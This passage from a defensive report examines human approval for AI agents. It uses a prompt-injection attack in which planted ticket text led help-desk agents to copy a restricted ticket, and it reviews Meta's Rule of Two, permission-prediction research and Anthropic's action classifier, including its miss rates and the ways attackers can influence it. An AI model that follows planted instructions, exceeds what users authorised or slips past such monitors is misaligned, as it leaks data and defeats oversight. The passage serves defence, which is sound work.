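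*SafeFlow* (2026) handles some of these cases with release rules that a company writes in advance. The software lets labelled data out only if the task needs it and the recipient is authorised, and a model's explanation cannot remove a label. These rules suit routine releases, such as sending customers their own invoices. They are much harder to write for text that nobody has read yet, such as a sentence in a new ticket.

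Prudentia lets users endorse untrusted data, but Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting them remove the confidentiality label from a piece of data. Whether a release is appropriate depends on the recipient and the occasion, so Prudentia prompts the user about each release. Microsoft's sample rule for workplace chat also prompts the user when an agent has read untrusted text and some members of a channel aren't allowed to read the message. The prompt names the people who would gain access, information that an administrator looking at an ordinary update to INC0000002 would have lacked.

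## Which actions should still wait for a person?

A person's approval is worth the delay when software can't determine whether an action should go ahead, and the action would either show data to someone who couldn't see it before or be impossible to undo. Few of a help-desk agent's actions meet these conditions, but the ones that do can be hard to identify. For example, the edit that leaked the restricted ticket INC0000001 looked like routine work.

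A company can decide which actions wait for a person by setting rules in advance or by having a model judge each action as it comes up. Simple rules tend to delay too much harmless work. Anthropic's reviewing model rarely does that, but it missed 6 to 17 percent of the dangerous actions in Anthropic's first published tests.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties that an agent may have:

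- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent may have any two of these within a session. If a job needs all three, the agent must not work autonomously and needs human approval "or another reliable means of validation".

Meta's rule builds on Willison's three ingredients, but its third property covers any change the agent can make as well as communication with the outside. Editing a ticket therefore counts, which matters because Costello's attack got the data out through an edit.

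The ticket agents had all three properties. A company could remove any one of them, at a different cost each time.

| Properties kept | What the agents may do | Effect on Costello's attack | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Read any ticket, but change nothing without approval | The copy waits for a person | Automatic updates |
| A and C | Read and update only the attacker's ticket, INC0000002 | The agents have no private text to copy | Answers recorded in other tickets |
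| B and C | Work only on tickets from trusted staff | The planted text never reaches an agent | Automatic handling of everyone else's tickets |

An administrator who applied the rule to each agent separately could still miss the danger that the sorting agent and the records agent together have all three properties. The sorting agent reads outsiders' tickets and private ones but can't change anything, so it has two. The records agent reads and changes private records, so it also has two if the administrator assumes that its requests come from trusted colleagues.

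The rule should therefore cover every agent that can pass text to another. Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window, without the earlier text. A recruited agent may well start that way, but the request it receives can contain the planted instruction, so a hand-off shouldn't count as a new session.

If the rule is applied strictly to a whole team, almost any help-desk team would need approval even to change a ticket's category, because the team reads outsiders' tickets, opens private records and updates something. Under a more practical version, an agent would acquire property A when it received free text from an agent that had read untrusted content, but not when it received only a category from a fixed list.

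Meta also allows an agent to change its combination of properties during a session. It might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A ticket agent could update INC0000002, then give up its editing tools before reading anything else. This is a crude form of information-flow control that doesn't require labels on individual tickets. But it doesn't help an agent that must search old tickets for a solution before writing the reply.

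Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a warning blindly, and that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, so an agent with only B and C could still overshare. It also expects the rule to fit some background jobs badly because human approval would be disruptive or ineffective. Meta is researching whether other models could supervise instead, but for now it prefers ordinary software limits and human approval.

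### Predicting what a user would allow

Software could ask less often if it learned from a person's earlier answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. Participants decided whether the assistant could share various kinds of data with tools such as a travel-booking service. They could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for that occasion only. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need.

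The researchers then built a program to predict the "always" and "never" answers. It gave a language model the person's earlier decisions and some background, such as their attitude to privacy. It added predictions based on the choices of people with similar histories, made with collaborative filtering, a technique shops use for recommendations.

The program predicted 85.1 percent of the answers correctly. It would have shared 15.2 percent of the data that people wanted to withhold and withheld 14.8 percent of what they were willing to share. Accuracy rose to 94.4 percent when it decided only the 25.9 percent of requests where its confidence was highest, but the user would have to decide the rest.

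People chose to share in 69 percent of the test decisions, so a program that always shared would have matched their answers 69 percent of the time. Wu's program matched 66.9 percent of answers when it had no history for a user, and 77.7 percent after seeing that user's answers to one to four earlier questions.

The test also left out answers that applied to only one occasion. For data that the tasks needed, people chose "always" or "never" less than half the time on average. The program was therefore predicting only the decisions that people felt able to make permanently, which are probably the easier ones.

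A more serious weakness for security is that people often make unsafe choices. Participants agreed to share data about 78 percent of the time when they mistakenly believed a task needed it, and 38 percent of the time even when they correctly thought it was unnecessary. A program that learns from these answers will reproduce the oversharing.

Wu and colleagues suggest leaving uncertain cases to the user, and perhaps excluding kinds of data that people strongly disagree about, such as account credentials. That is reasonable for personal preferences, but help-desk software can check the access list instead of guessing.

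### A classifier that reviews actions

Anthropic uses a model to judge the actions themselves. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a system that replaces most approval requests in the company's programming agent. It sorts actions into three groups:

1. Tools that only read or search run at once.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run at once, because programmers can review them with version control.
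3. Most other actions, including commands, web requests and starting a subagent, go to a classifier. At launch this was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a set of written rules.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model checks the action again and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Anthropic measured the errors after each stage.

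| Test | Quick check only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, out of 52 that agents really attempted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, out of 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent figure represents about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

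When the software blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer method. The software calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the run.

Whether auto mode's classifier is good enough depends on how well users catch dangerous commands themselves. When auto mode launched, users were approving 93 percent of requests. Anthropic then compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. In each session, Anthropic replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, which is direct evidence of approval fatigue.

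The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also sells the product and wanted to make auto mode the default. But the gap is large enough that these caveats probably don't reverse it for programming commands. It's still unclear how the classifier would compare with a trained reviewer who sees only a few requests.

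The outside tests had mixed results. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier initially missed 12 percent of them, and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without the safeguards, attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. The same attacks worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19 percent of the time without supervision and 5.8 percent with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer. That result is better evidence that an automatic reviewer can help, though some attacks still got through.

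BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment in which auto mode did much worse. Running with Sonnet 4.6, it missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised (81 percent) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. This was partly because some actions never reached the classifier, but the miss rate was still 70 percent among those in the third group. This is a second-hand account of an early version, so the exact figures deserve caution, but it suggests that Anthropic's rates may not hold for other kinds of work.

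The second group of actions would be a particular problem on a help desk. Letting edits run because someone can undo them makes sense for code in a private project. If a company treated tickets the same way, the update to INC0000002 would run without a check. An administrator could restore the old text later, but the attacker might already have read the new text.

### Keeping planted text away from the reviewer

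A reviewing model can have the same weakness as the agent, so a persuasive false instruction in a ticket may mislead both if both read it. The agent might also rephrase the attacker's argument for the reviewer, for example by telling it that the user had already approved copying the data.

Anthropic therefore shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's attempted actions, not the agent's messages or tool results. Suppose a file contains an instruction for an agent to send its passwords to a web address "for validation". The classifier evaluates the attempt to send passwords to an outside address, which the user didn't request, without receiving the file's explanation. A separate filter scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent, so an attack has to get past two checks that use different information.

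Anthropic found that the classifier caught less overreach when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the least when given only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions the user had clearly asked for.

When the results are hidden, the classifier can't check where a value came from. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. An attacker who controls the agent can also still influence what the classifier reads, because a tool call contains text that the agent wrote.

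In the ServiceNow attack, a classifier like this would receive the administrator's request to handle INC0000002, then an attempt to read INC0000001, then an update to INC0000002. That sequence is suspicious but not conclusive, so the classifier would also need information about who can open each ticket. Software can supply this from the access list without exposing the classifier to an outsider's text. Anthropic has done something similar for code by giving its classifier a check on whether a destination is public, private or trusted.

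Hand-offs need their own check, because a subagent treats the orchestrator's instruction as its user's request. Anthropic runs the classifier before the hand-off, while it can still compare the instruction with what the person asked for. For the ticket agents, the check would run when the sorting agent asked the records agent to fetch INC0000001. The classifier also reviews the subagent's actions before the answer goes back, but it can then only add a warning, which is too late if the subagent has already written the stolen text into a ticket.

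### The dispute over scale

Security specialists disagree about how much a person should still approve. IANS's conference report *Black Hat* (2026) recommends automating reversible, high-volume work and keeping approval for actions that could disrupt operations or do irreversible damage. ISACA's *RSA 2026 The Agent Revolution Is Already Here* describes a stricter model in which an agent must obtain a person's cryptographic signature before it transfers money, deploys code or accesses sensitive data. A person could still sign without reading the request, so the signature would prove only that they approved it.

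Others think this approach will break down as the number of agents grows. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) argues this for companies that will soon run thousands of agents. A column in SC Media calls this the "oversight arithmetic problem".

The number of reviewers needed depends mostly on the share of actions that require approval. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 1,920 actions in an eight-hour day, the pace of the agent in the earlier 40-action example. At 15 seconds per request, approving every action would occupy 1,000 people. Approving only 0.8 percent of actions, the share that looked irreversible in Anthropic's sample, would occupy eight people, or 160 if each decision took five minutes. Selective approval can therefore work for thousands of agents if requests are rare or easy to judge, but otherwise it requires a large staff.

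Some objections to human checkpoints concern defence against cyberattacks. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) quotes Google Cloud's chief operating officer, who said that a human in the loop is "just too slow" in many defence processes because an attacker's agents can break in within 30 seconds. That is a good reason to let software lock an account or block a connection at once, but not to let an agent email personnel records without a person's approval.

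ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* proposes that people audit the rules governing agents rather than each transaction. Fotis Chantzis, who leads agent security at OpenAI, told IANS that supervising software can assess an agent's requests for more privileges without a person approving every step. Auditing the rules is probably a better use of an expert's time than reading thousands of requests. But if the rules have a gap, auditors may find it only after a leak, and the organization may not be able to stop its agents quickly. In an ISACA poll, 56 percent of respondents didn't know how fast they could halt an AI system after a security incident.

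Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that large groups of agents should be illegal because people can't supervise them. Davenport thinks a person can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. That limit is plausible for someone who has to follow everything the agents do. But a reviewer who decides only whether certain data may go to a certain person has a much narrower task, and software can gather these requests from many agents.

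The two main camps disagree less than their slogans suggest, since neither wants a person to approve every action. They still disagree about whether companies can identify the dangerous actions well enough in advance.

### What official guidance asks for

Singapore's government takes a position between the two. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow "becomes impractical at scale". It recommends that organisations first limit what agents can do, then define checkpoints for significant steps, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions.

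The framework's examples show how much the choice of threshold matters. Under close supervision, an agent needs approval to write to a database or make a payment. Under looser supervision, it needs approval only to delete a database or to pay more than a set amount. Only close supervision would have stopped the ServiceNow agents before they made the copy.

IMDA also recommends that organisations regularly audit their human oversight. The May 2026 version of its guidance added monitoring of how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond.

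The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity agency, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with partners in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the document asks for human approval where "the cost of error is high", and gives system resets, network egress (data leaving the network) and the deletion of critical records as examples. Editing a ticket is not among them, so a company that copied only the examples into its settings would not block Costello's route, although the general principle would cover it.

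Later Australian advice is broader. In July, ASD (2026) recommended giving agents minimum permissions and requiring approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions". "Sensitive" could include disclosing a restricted ticket, but each company must decide that itself. In August, after an agent behaved in an unintended way, ASD (2026) advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

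All of this guidance classifies actions by their impact, and much of it gives special weight to whether they can be reversed. For data leaks, a company should consider whether the disclosure can be reversed, rather than whether the edit can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions somebody has authorised, so security teams must also verify on whose behalf the agent acts.

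### Sorting the ticket agents' tools

The ticket agents can use a tool freely if even its worst misuse would be easy to correct and would reveal nothing to anyone who couldn't already see it. They should use a tool within limits if software can separate the safe uses from the unsafe ones. They should wait for a person if the right decision depends on something no system records, such as whether a customer ought to receive a fix described in a restricted ticket.

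The table applies this test to a team like Costello's, assuming that the company labels each ticket with who may read it and keeps those labels attached as agents pass text along.

| Tool or action | Setting | Limit, or what the reviewer should see |
|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket the administrator named | Run freely | |
| Search published help articles | Run freely | |
| Set the ticket's category | Run freely | The tool accepts only categories from a fixed list |
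| Read other tickets | Run within limits | Whatever the agent writes afterwards keeps the stricter label |
| Ask another agent for help | Run within limits | Only agents on the same small team, with the original request and all labels attached |
| Update the named ticket | Run within limits | Everyone who can open the ticket must already be allowed to read the new text |
| Email the ticket's owner | Run within limits | The address comes from the user record, and the text passes the same check on readers |
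| Put text from a restricted ticket where new people can read it | Ask first | The exact text, its source and the names of the new readers |
| Email any other address | Ask first | The full message, the recipient and the source of the address |
| Delete a record | Ask first | The record and anything that depends on it |
| Give an account a new role | Ask first | The account, the new powers and who requested them |

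The last two tools would be better left out, because sorting tickets requires neither. If the company keeps the tool for changing roles, someone other than the administrator who started the agents should approve each change. The administrator may be expecting the job to finish and could approve the change out of habit.

With these settings, two agents on the same team could still fetch INC0000001, but the software would hold the update because the text's label excludes the attacker. An administrator who had only asked for the ticket to be sorted would have a clear reason to refuse once the approval request named the new reader.

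Tickets without a label should count as restricted until somebody classifies them. That will produce unnecessary requests at first, mostly in the parts of the system where the company knows least about its data.

The right reviewer also varies. The administrator knows what the agents were supposed to do, but the personnel manager who owns INC0000001 can better judge whether one sentence from it can go to a customer. Sending the request to the data's owner also gives the decision to someone who didn't start the job.

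Suppose the agents handle 1,000 tickets a day with eight tool calls each, and one ticket in 50 needs something from a restricted record. Staff would receive 20 requests a day instead of 8,000, and could spend three minutes on each and finish in an hour. When a request arrives at night, the software can hold that update while the agents set the category and send the customer any published article that might help.
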